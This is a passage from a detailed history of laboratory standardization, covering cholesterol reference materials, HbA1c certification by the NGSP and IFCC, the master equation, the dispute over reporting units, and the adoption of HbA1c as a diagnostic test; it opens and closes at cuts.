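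*Evaluating Commutability of Control Materials in Three Nordic External Quality Assessment Schemes* reports similar results. On three manufacturers' methods, unmodified serum stored at −80 °C was commutable for total cholesterol, HDL and triglycerides, but the result for LDL was inconclusive. Unmodified serum stored at −20 °C was not commutable for LDL, and a modified material was not commutable for HDL or LDL.

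### Correcting for a material that fails

If a reference material is not commutable for one method, the manufacturer can correct for the discrepancy. The IFCC working group published a procedure for this in 2020 (Mackay and Miller, *IFCC Working Group Recommendations for Correction of Bias Caused by Noncommutability*), 47 years after chemists at the New York State Department of Health introduced the term commutability. In the example of Method Y, the manufacturer would enter the processed material's value as 184 instead of 200, and patients' results would then be correct.

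Manufacturers already did something similar with the calibrators they sell. Miller and colleagues note that such a calibrator need not be commutable, because the manufacturer can choose a value that suits its own method. That value would be wrong for other methods, so a laboratory that used the calibrator labelled 184 with Method X would report 184 for a patient whose true value was 200.

A correction works only while the discrepancy stays the same. If a new batch of reagents makes Method Y read the material 4% too low instead of 8%, and the manufacturer keeps the old correction, a patient with a true value of 200 will get about 192. Mackay and Miller therefore want manufacturers to check the correction periodically. They also require a precise estimate of the discrepancy, so although the correction can make an unsuitable reference material usable, the manufacturer still has to collect many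 patient blood samples.

The correction adds a step between the reference material and the manufacturer's own calibrators in the calibration chain set out by ISO 17511, the international standard on traceability. English and Lenters-Westra explain that international standards require manufacturers to document traceability, and that European law requires them to guarantee traceability to higher-order methods and materials. Even a fully documented chain will pass on a bias if it includes a material that is not commutable. Miller and colleagues make the manufacturer responsible for checking commutability. They also want a reference material's certificate to state the commutability criterion its producer used and the instruments and reagent batches for which the material proved commutable.

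### What fresh samples cost

INSTAND's survey of May 2024 shows how much work fresh serum takes. Its supplier screened ten potential donors two months ahead and chose four whose results included some abnormal values. Each donation yielded at most a few hundred portions of 0.4 ml, while a vial of the freeze-dried material holds 5 ml. INSTAND had to dispatch the serum in cooled packages within 50 hours of the donation. It normally runs this survey six times a year, with two samples each time. It can order a spiked pool with a particular cholesterol level, but not a donor with one. A survey of 5,000 laboratories would need about ten donations for each sample, and unless the organiser pooled them, laboratories would measure different people's blood.

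Vierbaum and colleagues propose occasionally adding fresh sera to an ordinary survey. Because many laboratories use each method, their average gives a good estimate of the method's bias on those sera. By the Virginia chemists' calculation, four sera are too few to judge a single laboratory, and one may come from a donor whose blood is unusual. Regulators took a cheaper approach and widened the pass limits to allow for matrix effects, but wider limits also let real biases through.

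Fresh samples are most useful when manufacturers calibrate their methods, because a single comparison affects every laboratory that uses the method. Myers and colleagues attribute manufacturers' trouble tracing their results to the national cholesterol reference to matrix effects. CDC's network requires about 40 fresh samples for a certificate, which is few given that the comparison can correct thousands of instruments. For routine surveys of total cholesterol, unmodified serum frozen at −80 °C seems adequate with most current methods. Fresh samples are more clearly needed for LDL cholesterol and for HbA1c devices that give inaccurate results on frozen blood.

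## Tying HbA1c assays to the diabetes trial, 1983 to 2007

In the 1980s, HbA1c laboratories often measured different substances, whereas cholesterol laboratories measured the same substance but disagreed about how much of it a sample contained. Some HbA1c laboratories reported HbA1c itself. Others reported HbA1, which also includes two smaller fractions that leave an ion-exchange column early. Laboratories with boronate affinity columns reported total glycated haemoglobin, which includes haemoglobin with glucose attached at other sites. One tube of blood might contain 8.0% HbA1c, 9.5% HbA1 and 9.9% total glycated haemoglobin (invented figures), so three laboratories could correctly report three different numbers.

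In 1989, CAP changed its survey to take account of this, grouping results by the component each laboratory measured and switching to a sample material that its organisers thought would suit all the methods better. Naito, Goldstein and colleagues (1991), in *Interlaboratory comparison of glycohemoglobin results*, report that agreement then improved for some methods, but variability within and between types of method was "still very great". As late as 1993, only half of the surveyed laboratories reported HbA1c or an equivalent, according to Little (2003), in *Glycated Hemoglobin Standardization*.

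In a comparison of 111 laboratories, published in 1994, the between-laboratory CV was 25% for a freeze-dried sample with a low value (5.5%) and 15% for one with a high value (14.1%). Most of the disagreement was between methods. Laboratories that used the same method had CVs of 10% and 6% on the two samples, while the CVs between methods were 18% and 16%.

### A trial with one laboratory

The Diabetes Control and Complications Trial (DCCT) avoided the problem by sending all its samples to one laboratory. It ran from 1983 to 1993 at 29 clinics in the United States and Canada, and enrolled 1,441 people aged 13 to 39 with type 1 diabetes, in which the body makes little or no insulin. The investigators randomly assigned each person to conventional treatment or to intensive treatment, which meant at least three insulin injections a day or an insulin pump, with doses guided by frequent glucose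 tests.

The clinics took blood for HbA1c every three months and sent it to a central laboratory at the University of Minnesota. *Quality Control Measures over 30 Years in a Multicenter Clinical Study* (Lorenzi, Braffett and colleagues, 2015) describes how the trial and its follow-up study kept the measurements consistent. The laboratory used the same type of assay throughout, high-performance ion-exchange chromatography. Clinics split some samples in two so that the investigators could compare the two results. Before adopting new equipment or a new procedure, the investigators tested it against the old one.

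Intensive treatment lowered HbA1c by about 2 percentage points compared with conventional treatment and greatly reduced damage to the small blood vessels of the eyes and kidneys (Sandler and McDonnell, 2016, *The role of hemoglobin A1c in the assessment of diabetes*). It also reduced nerve damage. Because the investigators assigned treatment at random, the trial is strong evidence that the treatment caused these benefits. The trial also showed how the risk of complications rose with HbA1c, which gave doctors a basis for choosing a target. As in the Lipid Research Clinics trial, finding that relationship required measurements that stayed consistent over the years.

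In 1994 the American Diabetes Association began to recommend specific HbA1c targets, but most doctors' laboratories had not tied their results to the trial's assay. Suppose a doctor aims for 7% on the trial's scale, but the local laboratory reports total glycated haemoglobin, which is 8.6% when HbA1c is 7%. A patient who has reached the target will appear to be well above it, and the doctor may prescribe more insulin, which can push blood glucose dangerously low. If the laboratory's results are too low, the doctor may undertreat a patient.

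### One calibrator for every laboratory

The simplest remedy was to send every laboratory the same calibrators. Suppose three calibrators have assigned HbA1c values of 5%, 9% and 13%, and a laboratory's affinity method gives 6.0%, 11.2% and 16.4%. The points lie on a straight line:

laboratory's reading = (1.3 × HbA1c) − 0.5

When a patient's sample reads 9.9%, the laboratory solves the equation for HbA1c and reports 8.0%. This works as long as total glycated haemoglobin rises with HbA1c in patients and the calibrators are commutable.

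In 1986, Little, Erhart and colleagues tried the approach in *Interlaboratory standardization of glycated hemoglobin determinations*. They prepared calibrators by bursting red cells from people with and without diabetes, and assigned values by repeated measurements on their own chromatographic system. A clinical laboratory then used the calibrators with two commercial methods, one based on ion exchange and one on affinity. Its results had a correlation of 0.99 with the research laboratory's and did not differ significantly from them. The second finding matters because results that are all 30% too high can still correlate perfectly with the right ones. The researchers concluded that standardization between laboratories was feasible.

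*Standardization of Glycohemoglobin Determinations in the Clinical Laboratory* (Little, Goldstein and colleagues, 1992) describes one laboratory's three years of running three calibrators with every batch of an affinity assay. Calibration removed the differences between reagent batches and brought the CV between runs, which had ranged from 3.2% to 7.9%, below 5%. In 91 samples, the calibrated results showed no clinically significant difference from HbA1c measured by ion exchange.

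These successes involved very few methods. The 1994 comparison tested the idea on 21 methods. Its organisers assigned the calibrators' values from the results of nine participants who used the same chromatograph. Calibration greatly reduced the spread, but both the calibrators and the test samples were freeze-dried, which may have made calibration look more effective than it was, as pooled serum may have done in the Dutch cholesterol trial. For *Standardization of Glycohemoglobin Results and Reference Values in Whole-Blood*, Weykamp, Penders and colleagues therefore gave 103 laboratories freeze-dried calibrators along with samples of whole blood.

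| Sample | Between-laboratory CV before calibration | After calibration | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze-dried, 5.5% | 25% | 7% | 72% |
| Freeze-dried, 14.1% | 15% | 4% | 73% |
| Whole blood, 5% | 16% | 9% | 44% |
| Whole blood, 9% | 11% | 6% | 45% |

Calibration removed nearly three quarters of the spread in freeze-dried samples but less than half of it in whole blood. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different concentrations, but the whole-blood experiment is the better guide to how much calibration would have helped patients. For a patient with an HbA1c of 9%, a CV of 6% means that about one laboratory in twenty would report less than 7.9% or more than 10.1%. The table also suggests that surveys with freeze-dried samples exaggerated how much laboratories disagreed about patients' blood before calibration.

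Little and others had already found in a 1992 study that a common calibrator did not work for a number of methods because of the matrix effect. No single material suited every method, and a new method might need a different one.

### From laboratories to manufacturers

In April 1993 the American Association for Clinical Chemistry set up a subcommittee to plan how laboratories could relate their results to those of the DCCT. According to *Background*, a history by the National Glycohemoglobin Standardization Program (NGSP), the subcommittee concluded that manufacturers should standardize most methods, because they could find out which materials and procedures suited each one. It wanted manufacturers to check the outcome by comparing their methods with the DCCT's on fresh blood.

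The NGSP began in 1996, modelled on CDC's cholesterol network. Its central laboratory, at the University of Missouri, set the initial calibration to match DCCT values. That laboratory and several backups, called primary reference laboratories, use the trial's assay, which uses a resin called Bio-Rex 70 to separate the forms of haemoglobin by charge. Secondary reference laboratories work directly with manufacturers. Every month NGSP compares their results with the central laboratory's, so that a manufacturer should get much the same answer from any of them.

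A manufacturer can choose how to align its results with the DCCT scale. It may change the values assigned to its calibrators or build a conversion equation into the instrument. A secondary laboratory can help by measuring fresh samples or suggesting provisional calibrator values. This freedom solved the problem that had made the common calibrator fail, since a manufacturer's own calibrator has to suit only one method.

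### Forty samples

A manufacturer seeking a certificate and a secondary laboratory each measure portions of the same 40 blood samples, which may be fresh or freshly frozen. Both send their results straight to the programme's coordinating office, which analyses them. Under the NGSP's current rules, at least 36 of the manufacturer's 40 results must lie within 5% of the secondary laboratory's averages. If that laboratory's average for a sample is 8.0%, a manufacturer's result between 7.6% and 8.4% is within the limit.

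CDC's cholesterol protocol sets separate limits for bias and scatter, while the NGSP's rule for manufacturers combines them. The NGSP rule has become stricter over time. From 2014 to 2018, it required 37 of 40 results to be within 6% of the secondary laboratory's. The newer rule allows one more result outside the limits but narrows them, and the narrower limits have the larger effect. The table shows the chance that a hypothetical method would pass if its percentage differences from the secondary laboratory are normally distributed.

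| Method's bias | Standard deviation of the differences | Chance of passing, 2014 to 2018 | Chance of passing since 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5% | Over 99% | 97% |
| 2% | 2.5% | 82% | 49% |
| 3% | 2.5% | 31% | 5% |
| 3% | 1.5% | 99% | 70% |

A method with a 3% bias now has little chance of passing if its results are fairly scattered, but it will usually pass if they are precise, because precision can make up for bias under any total-error limit.

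A certificate lasts one year and covers only the batches of reagents and calibrator that the manufacturer tested. The basic fee is $4,500, according to NGSP's *Obtaining Certification*. A manufacturer that fails must find the cause, correct it and explain how the correction will reach instruments already in use. After a second failure, it must wait a year before trying again. For a point-of-care device, the resubmission must include three batches of reagents, and each must pass.

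If a result is far out of line, the coordinating office investigates whether something about the blood caused it. If so, the manufacturer can replace the sample. This is fair to a manufacturer whose method is well calibrated, but the certificate therefore reveals little about how the method performs on unusual blood, such as that of a patient with a haemoglobin variant.

Laboratories can seek certificates too, as they can for cholesterol. For laboratories that serve clinical trials, NGSP requires 37 of the 40 results to be within 5% and sends ten fresh samples every quarter to check for drift. The laboratory's average difference from the reference must not exceed 0.30 percentage points.

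### Results to 2007

The programme needed to check whether certified methods agreed in ordinary laboratories, but CAP's old survey samples were unsuitable for this. In 1996 CAP began a pilot survey with fresh whole blood, which it pools and ships overnight in cold packs. The secondary reference laboratories measure the same pools, and the average of their results becomes the target.

By the end of 2002, 98% of about 2,000 surveyed laboratories reported HbA1c or an equivalent, and 97% used a certified method. Little reports that the between-laboratory CV was below 5% for most certified methods. Because that figure covers laboratories that share a method, it should be compared with the 10% and 6% in the 1994 study, not with that study's overall figures of 25% and 15%.

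The average result of every certified method was within 0.8 percentage points of the target at all concentrations. This was a great improvement on the time when laboratories reported different substances, but 0.8 is still a large error. A patient with a true value of 7.0% could get 7.8% from one method and 6.2% from another that erred as far in the opposite direction. That 1.6-point gap would be most of the difference between the two treatment groups in the DCCT. An individual laboratory could also be further from the target than its method's average.

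CAP did not start grading laboratories against the NGSP targets until 2007. The change mattered because laboratories had many methods to choose from. Westgard QC cites a count of at least 30 in draft guidelines from that year.

Certification probably deserves more credit for improving agreement in HbA1c than in cholesterol, where most of the improvement in between-laboratory CVs came before CDC's network existed. HbA1c methods still disagreed widely in the early 1990s, just before the NGSP began. Laboratories were also replacing older instruments, and the DCCT gave them a reason to switch to HbA1c whether or not anyone certified their methods. But the calibration trials kept the instruments the same, and putting results on a common scale still removed nearly half of the spread in whole blood, even with calibrators that suited some methods badly. A large part of the improvement can therefore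 be explained without newer instruments.

### Choosing an imperfect anchor

The DCCT assay wasn't specific to HbA1c, which made its values too high, as *Standardization of two immunological HbA1c routine assays* (2003) points out. The subcommittee chose it anyway as an interim reference while chemists worked on purified standards and better methods.

The main reason for tying HbA1c assays to the trial was the link to patients' outcomes, as with CDC's decision to keep the Abell-Kendall method. Suppose the DCCT assay reads 1.5 percentage points too high (an invented figure) and a laboratory in 1996 adopts a perfect method. A patient whose result would have been 8.5% in the trial now gets 7.0%. A doctor aiming for 7% because of the trial will wrongly conclude that the treatment is working well enough, although the patient's risk is that of someone who had 8.5% in the trial. An equation could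 convert one scale to the other, but only after someone had developed the perfect method and compared it with the DCCT assay.

The subcommittee could also act quickly because the follow-up study still used the trial's assay, and reference laboratories could compare their results with it directly. This makes the case for continuity stronger than for cholesterol, where the Framingham Study had begun before the reference method existed. Waiting for a purified standard would have left doctors with targets they couldn't use.

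The choice had drawbacks, though. Calibration can align a more specific assay with the DCCT scale on average, but the two will still give different results for a patient whose blood contains an unusual amount of the other material that the DCCT assay counts. The DCCT assay could also drift, as any comparison method can, and the backup laboratories offered limited protection because they used the same assay. Later comparisons with an independent reference procedure found no drift in the NGSP's scale, but the scale used in Japan moved by 0.03 percentage points a year, which would add up to 0.3 points in a decade.

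Despite the word "standardization" in its name, the NGSP was therefore, strictly speaking, harmonizing results. Japan and Sweden had chosen different comparison methods, so laboratories within each country could agree with one another and still report a different percentage from laboratories abroad for the same blood.

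## The IFCC reference procedure for HbA1c and the dispute over units, 1995 to the 2010s

In the early 2000s, the same blood could give an HbA1c of 7.0% in the United States, 6.6% in Japan and 6.1% in Sweden. Weykamp, John and colleagues (2008), in *The IFCC Reference Measurement System for HbA1c*, give these figures for blood in which about 5.3% of the haemoglobin carries glucose at the end of the beta chain. Each country had standardised its laboratories' results to its own ion-exchange method, and all three methods counted other material as HbA1c.

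Anything with nearly the same charge as HbA1c leaves an ion-exchange column with it. *Defining HbA1c* (Jeppsson, 2007) shows that the HbA1c peak can also contain carbamylated haemoglobin, in which a breakdown product of urea has attached to the molecule. On older columns, the peak also included an early form of HbA1c in which glucose has not yet attached permanently. The Bio-Rex 70 resin used in the DCCT separated HbA1c from such material less well than the Japanese and Swedish columns did.

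Swedish laboratories followed an ion-exchange method called Mono S, which had no calibrators. It divided the area of the HbA1c peak by the area of all the peaks, so anything else under the HbA1c peak was counted as HbA1c. Japan began its scheme in 1993 with common calibrators, and the Japan Diabetes Society assigned their values. Its comparison method was another ion-exchange system, the KO500. In 2010 the society decided to report NGSP values alongside its own. According to English and Lenters-Westra, it calculated them by adding 0.4 percentage points to its own values.

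This correction works because the gap hardly depends on the patient's HbA1c. In the equations that Weykamp and colleagues fitted to 12 comparisons, the gap is about 0.4 points at both low and high values. A single number would not have worked for Sweden's results, which were about 1.0 point below NGSP's at an NGSP value of 5% but only about 0.5 points below at 12%.

If other countries had adopted the American scale, they would have adopted its error too. Manufacturers would also have been unable to meet Europe's traceability rules, which date from a 1998 directive, because the NGSP had neither a pure calibrator nor a higher-order reference method. The IFCC had set up a working group in 1995 to develop both.

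### Measuring six amino acids

The working group began by defining HbA1c. According to NGSP's *IFCC Standardization of HbA1c*, it is hemoglobin with glucose irreversibly attached to the end of one or both beta chains, and the same molecule may also carry glucose elsewhere. Whole HbA1c molecules can therefore differ in charge and weight, which makes them awkward to measure.

*Approved IFCC Reference Method for the Measurement of HbA1c in Human Blood* (Jeppsson, Kobold and colleagues, 2002) avoids the difficulty by measuring only the end of the beta chain. The chemist washes the red cells and bursts them to release the haemoglobin. The enzyme endoproteinase Glu-C then cuts each beta chain, which has 146 amino acids, after the sixth. The fragment, called a hexapeptide, consists of valine, histidine, leucine, threonine, proline and glutamic acid. Glucose attaches to haemoglobin at the end valine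 and at lysines. The hexapeptide contains no lysine, so the chemist has only two fragments to measure, one with glucose and one without.

Liquid chromatography separates these fragments from the rest of the mixture, and the laboratory then measures them in one of two ways. It can use a mass spectrometer, which distinguishes them by weight because glucose adds 162 units to a fragment that otherwise weighs about 695. Or it can separate them further by capillary electrophoresis and measure how much ultraviolet light each absorbs. Jeppsson and colleagues found that the two methods gave identical results.

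Equal amounts of the two fragments may not produce equal signals, so the procedure needs calibrators. Chemists make these by mixing known amounts of purified HbA1c and purified HbA0, which is haemoglobin without attached glucose. They purify each using ion exchange and boronate affinity. Using both methods helps because carbamylated haemoglobin can behave like HbA1c on an ion-exchange column but has no sugar to bind to the boronate.

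The mixtures go through the same steps as a patient's blood. Jeppsson's slides give this calibration line for the electrophoresis version:

signal ratio = (0.9087 × true ratio) − 0.0015

Suppose a patient's glycated and unglycated fragments give a signal ratio of 0.0494. Solving the equation gives a true ratio of 0.056, or 56 glycated fragments for every 1,000 unglycated ones. So 56 of every 1,056 fragments are glycated, or 53 of every 1,000, and the result is 53 mmol/mol.

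Some inherited haemoglobin variants complicate the procedure. In sickle haemoglobin and haemoglobin C, another amino acid replaces the glutamic acid at which the enzyme cuts, so those chains should not release the usual fragment. In someone with one normal and one variant gene, the procedure would presumably measure only the normal haemoglobin.

### A network of reference laboratories

The national societies of clinical chemistry unanimously accepted the IFCC procedure in 2001, according to the Nordic journal Klinisk Biokemi i Norden (2008). The procedure is too complicated for routine testing, so the IFCC set up a network of reference laboratories to assign values to blood samples that manufacturers could use. The network had 14 laboratories by 2008 and later grew to 21.

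The laboratories measure the same samples twice a year to keep their approval. Between 2003 and 2006 they passed 95 times out of 105, failed five times and submitted no results five times. A laboratory that misses two rounds in a row loses its place, but none had done so.

Even a good reference laboratory is not precise enough on its own. Weykamp and colleagues put the maximum CV at 3% for a value from one laboratory and 0.9% for a value from the whole network. The strictest goal for an ordinary hospital laboratory was 2%, so a manufacturer that relied on one reference laboratory could have started with more error than that goal allowed its customers in total.

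The network also checks its own calibrators. In a batch's first year, the laboratories measure it as if it were an unknown sample and compare the result with the amounts of HbA1c and HbA0 that went into it. In the second year they calibrate with it, and in the third they measure it again to see whether it has changed. Of the ten batches made between 2000 and 2006, one failed the first check because its measured value at one concentration differed from the expected value by 3.6 mmol/mol, three times the permitted difference.

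Each year the network assigns values to eight pools of whole blood for manufacturers. *Standardization of two immunological HbA1c routine assays* showed that ordinary methods could be recalibrated to the new scale. For blood with 5.3% HbA1c by the reference procedure, the fitted lines for the two recalibrated immunoassays give 5.3% and 5.2%.

English and Lenters-Westra describe a weak point further down the chain. Some manufacturers produce new batches too often to check each one against the network's blood samples. They may instead match a new batch to an older one of their own, which carries over any errors in the older batch.

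### The master equation

To keep the link with the DCCT, the IFCC and NGSP networks measured the same samples and worked out how to convert between their results. The outcome was the master equation:

NGSP (%) = 0.0915 × IFCC (mmol/mol) + 2.15

The equation converts 48 mmol/mol to 6.54% (4.39 + 2.15), which rounds to the diagnostic threshold of 6.5%, and 53 mmol/mol to 7.00% (4.85 + 2.15), a common treatment target. Because 10 mmol/mol is the same proportion as 1%, the table can show how much the NGSP scale overstates HbA1c.

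| IFCC result (mmol/mol) | The same result as a percentage | NGSP result | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3.0% | 4.9% | 1.9 |
| 48 | 4.8% | 6.5% | 1.7 |
| 53 | 5.3% | 7.0% | 1.7 |
| 100 | 10.0% | 11.3% | 1.3 |

The difference may change with HbA1c, because the slope of the line allows for that, but it must be nearly the same for all patients with the same HbA1c. Suppose two patients both have 48 mmol/mol, but the second has kidney failure and enough carbamylated haemoglobin to add 0.5 percentage points to the Bio-Rex column's result. The DCCT's method would give 6.5% for the first patient and 7.0% for the second, while the equation gives 6.5% for both. The converted result is the better guide to the second patient's glucose, since the extra half point has nothing to do with glucose, but it is not what the trial's laboratory would have reported. If most patients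 differed this much, nobody could use the equation to apply the trial's findings to an individual.

In the 12 comparisons from 2001 to 2006, the median correlation between the two networks' results was 0.999. The NGSP value that corresponded to 53 mmol/mol stayed between 6.96% and 7.05%. These results are strong evidence that the relationship is stable over time, but weaker evidence about individual patients, because each comparison used only a few samples. The networks now monitor the equation with pooled blood, which hides differences between donors.

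### The same scatter, two different CVs

The constant of 2.15 also affects how precise a laboratory appears. Suppose its results for a sample average 48 mmol/mol with a standard deviation of 1 mmol/mol.

| | Mean | Standard deviation | CV |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFCC units | 48 mmol/mol | 1 mmol/mol | 2.1% |
| NGSP units | 6.54% | 0.0915 percentage points | 1.4% |

Converting from IFCC to NGSP units adds 2.15 to every result. That raises the mean without increasing the scatter, so the CV falls by a third even though the laboratory is no more precise. The effect is greater at low concentrations, where 2.15 is a larger share of the result. *Whole Blood Donation Affects the Interpretation of Hemoglobin A1c* reports a CV of 1.91% in IFCC units and 1.11% in NGSP units for the same analyser.

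Weykamp therefore gives two goals for the CV between laboratories, below 5% in IFCC units and below 3.5% in NGSP units. The NGSP's 5% limit for certification likewise becomes about 7.4% in IFCC units at the diagnostic threshold. Comparing an American survey with a European one without checking the units makes the American laboratories look better than they are.

### Which number patients should see

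If the IFCC had kept percentages for its new, lower values, a result at the usual target would have dropped from 7.0% to 5.3%. *2010 Consensus Statement on the Worldwide Standardization of the Hemoglobin A1c Measurement* (Hanas and John, 2010) cites an earlier suggestion that lower percentages might worsen some patients' glucose control. The IFCC instead chose mmol/mol, in which the same result is 53, because nobody would confuse that number with 7.0.

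In 2007 the IFCC and three diabetes organisations, including the American Diabetes Association, agreed that the IFCC system was the only valid anchor for HbA1c. They recommended that laboratories everywhere report results both in mmol/mol and as an NGSP percentage calculated with the master equation. The 2010 statement repeated these points, called for medical journals to require both units, and specified whole numbers for mmol/mol and one decimal place for percentages.

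These rounding rules can produce a report that contradicts itself. A result of 47.2 mmol/mol converts to 6.47%, so the laboratory prints 47 mmol/mol, which falls in the range for prediabetes, and 6.5%, which indicates diabetes. Weykamp objects that reporting both units is impractical and notes that laboratories often report only one. That left each country to decide which unit to use.

Ian Young, a clinical biochemist in Belfast, argued for mmol/mol in a published debate with two American chemists (Young, Sacks and Gounden, in *Reporting HbA1c*). He said the new unit expressed the result in a scientifically correct way and made clear that the measurement had changed. It also prevented a common confusion in countries that report blood glucose in mmol/L, where an HbA1c of 7.0% looks like a glucose reading of 7.0 mmol/L but corresponds to an average glucose of about 8.6 mmol/L. English and Lenters-Westra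 add that European law requires International System (SI) units where possible, and that a percentage does not qualify.

Those who appeal to scientific correctness confuse the unit with the measurement method. As proportions, 4.8% and 48 mmol/mol are identical, so the percent sign does not make the NGSP scale inaccurate. The scale is inaccurate because the old method counted extra material as HbA1c.

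Mosca, Lapolla and Gillery (2013), in *Glycemic control in the clinical management of diabetic patients*, make a better scientific argument for IFCC units. They plotted the DCCT patients' average glucose against their HbA1c. In NGSP units, HbA1c was still well above zero where the line reached zero glucose. In IFCC units, the line passed through the origin, as it should if HbA1c forms only from glucose. This supports the IFCC scale as a chemical measurement, but it does not help a doctor choose a treatment. The argument also relies on extending the line far beyond the data, since no patient has a glucose of zero.

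David Sacks and Verena Gounden of the US National Institutes of Health argued for keeping the percentage. Many patients knew their HbA1c and their target of 7%, and the trials that established the value of treatment had reported percentages. A change would require a long education programme and new software. Many point-of-care devices could not be reprogrammed, so staff would have to convert their results, sometimes by hand, and would make mistakes. Sacks and Gounden thought that poorer countries should spend the money on better testing, and pointed out that no study had shown that the new unit benefited patients.

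Sacks had co-authored the 2008 progress report on the IFCC network, so the dispute was about units rather than the reference procedure. The choice of unit did not have to affect agreement between laboratories. English and Lenters-Westra report that the major manufacturers' instruments are now calibrated to the IFCC scale and calculate the percentage from it. A result of 7.0% is therefore usually converted from an IFCC result.

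### What happened when Britain changed

British laboratories reported both units from June 2009 and changed to mmol/mol alone in October 2011. An article published by Diabetes on the Net, a website for health professionals, complained that nobody had included people with diabetes in the decision.

The change let researchers test the fear that unfamiliar numbers would harm patients. Rigby, Atkin and colleagues (2013), in *Glycemic Control in the 12 Months following a Change to SI Hemoglobin*, compared the year before October 2011 with the year after, using 44,721 results from 13,197 people with diabetes. The median was 7.5% in both years. Among patients with a result above 8%, who most needed to understand the number and act on it, HbA1c later fell by a median of 0.2 points, whichever unit the laboratory had used.

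This is good evidence against a large, immediate harm, since so many patients took part. But the study had no comparison group in a region that kept percentages, and it followed patients for only a year after the change. The patients had also had more than two years to get used to seeing both numbers, so a country that switched abruptly might do worse.

No group in the study received the lower percentages, so the study could not have proved, as English and Lenters-Westra say it did, that a completely new set of numbers is less harmful than a small reduction in the old ones. It also found no improvement, so Sacks and Gounden's point about the lack of benefit remains valid.

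### Average glucose as a third option

Another proposal was to convert HbA1c into an average glucose level, which patients could compare with the readings on their meters. Haigh (2007) reports that the 2007 agreement included this figure, provided that a study then in progress met its criteria.

The study enrolled 507 people with and without diabetes at ten centres. They wore continuous glucose monitors for at least two days on four occasions and also took frequent finger-prick readings. NGSP gives the resulting equation:

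estimated average glucose (mg/dL) = (28.7 × HbA1c in NGSP %) − 46.7

An HbA1c of 7.0% therefore corresponds to an average glucose of about 154 mg/dL. The relationship explained 84% of the variation in average glucose between people, so estimates for individuals can still have large errors.

One reason is that red cells live longer in some people than in others, which gives glucose more time to attach. Mosca and colleagues cite research suggesting that this difference alone could produce HbA1c results from 7.5% to 9.9% in patients with similar glucose levels. The equation would convert 7.5% and 9.9% to average glucose levels of 169 and 237 mg/dL. A patient might mistake such a figure for a glucose measurement, although it is only a converted HbA1c result.

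The 2010 statement left estimated average glucose out of its recommendations because researchers had not studied all population groups adequately, but it allowed doctors to use the estimate when talking to individual patients. In the United States, the American Diabetes Association and the American Association for Clinical Chemistry still recommended that laboratories report it with HbA1c.

### Units in 2026

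Both units remain in use, and NGSP's website still offered a tool for converting between them in 2026. The table shows which units five countries use.

| Country | Unit |
|---|---|
| United Kingdom | mmol/mol only, since October 2011 |
| Australia | mmol/mol, recommended by professional bodies in 2011 |
| United States | NGSP percentage, with estimated average glucose recommended as an addition |
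| Japan | NGSP percentage only, since April 2014 |
| China | NGSP percentage as the common unit and mmol/mol as the international unit, under a 2022 guideline |

Australia's diabetes educators, pathologists and biochemists supported the country's recommendation, which Jones, Barker and colleagues (2011) explain in *Change of HbA1c reporting to the new SI units*.

English and Lenters-Westra call Japan's decision a step back scientifically, because the country replaced a more specific scale with a less specific one instead of adopting the IFCC's. But Japan wanted to make its results comparable with those abroad, and it did so for most of the countries that report percentages. A blood sample that Japanese laboratories would once have reported as 6.6% is now reported as 7.0%, as it would be in the United States.

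## How HbA1c became a diagnostic test, 1997 to 2011

Doctors had long used HbA1c to monitor patients already diagnosed with diabetes. To diagnose the disease, they measured blood glucose, either after an overnight fast or two hours after the patient drank a solution containing 75 g of glucose. HbA1c would have been more convenient, but a diagnostic test needs one threshold that works for every laboratory, and in the mid-1990s a patient's result still depended heavily on which laboratory measured it.

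### Why experts declined in 1997 and 2003

The American Diabetes Association set up the Expert Committee on the Diagnosis and Classification of Diabetes Mellitus in 1995. In its 1997 report, the committee based its thresholds on retinopathy, damage to the small blood vessels at the back of the eye that is fairly specific to diabetes. It had eye examination, glucose and HbA1c results for nearly 5,000 people: Pima Indians, Egyptians and participants in NHANES, a national American health survey.

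The committee divided each group into tenths, from the lowest results to the highest. Retinopathy was rare in the lower tenths and began to increase in the same tenth whether the committee ranked people by fasting glucose, two-hour glucose or HbA1c. HbA1c therefore identified people with eye damage about as well as glucose did. The committee used these data to lower the threshold for fasting glucose from 140 to 126 mg/dL but recommended against diagnosing diabetes by HbA1c.

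Lack of standardization was part of the reason, since the NGSP had begun only the year before. *A New Look at Screening and Diagnosing Diabetes Mellitus* (Saudek, Herman and colleagues, 2008) reports that the committee also thought the test would miss too many people with diabetes.

By 2003 the first objection was much weaker, at least in the United States, where nearly all surveyed laboratories used a certified method. The committee acknowledged this in a follow-up report but still declined to recommend HbA1c for diagnosis, because it saw other disadvantages. The World Health Organization (WHO) also rejected the test after a meeting in 2005. According to WHO's *Use of Glycated Haemoglobin (HbA1c) in the Diagnosis of Diabetes Mellitus* (2011), its experts thought the difficulty of measuring HbA1c accurately outweighed the test's convenience.

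### The case for 6.5%

In 2009 the International Expert Committee, with members appointed by the American, European and international diabetes associations, recommended diagnosing diabetes at an HbA1c of 6.5% (48 mmol/mol) or more.

Part of the committee's case was that glucose tests were worse than most doctors realised. In one analysis, 41% of glucose instruments had a significant bias, which could misclassify 12% of patients. Blood cells also keep consuming glucose in the tube, so a result can fall by 3 to 10 mg/dL within a few hours, even with a preservative. The committee put the day-to-day variation within a person at under 2% for HbA1c and 12% to 15% for fasting glucose. These figures may exaggerate the difference, since a study of 685 Americans that Saudek and colleagues cite found 3.6% for HbA1c and 5.7% for fasting glucose.

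The evidence for the diagnostic threshold of 6.5% came mainly from DETECT-2, which pooled earlier studies in which researchers had photographed the retinas of about 28,000 people in nine countries. When the analysts grouped people by HbA1c in steps of half a percentage point, moderate retinopathy began to increase at 6.5%. It was almost absent among the roughly 20,000 people below that level.

These data support a threshold near 6.5%, but their half-point steps are too coarse to fix it to a tenth of a point. WHO lists a later analysis by the same researcher, Colagiuri, in which 6.3% gave the best balance between missed cases and false alarms. In the other studies on WHO's list, the best threshold ranged from 5.7% to 7.6%. Nearly all of these studies measured HbA1c and examined the eyes at about the same time, although the damage may have taken years to develop. The only study with a threshold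 for predicting later retinopathy followed 700 people and arrived at 6.0%, but only 16% of those who developed retinopathy had started at or above that level.

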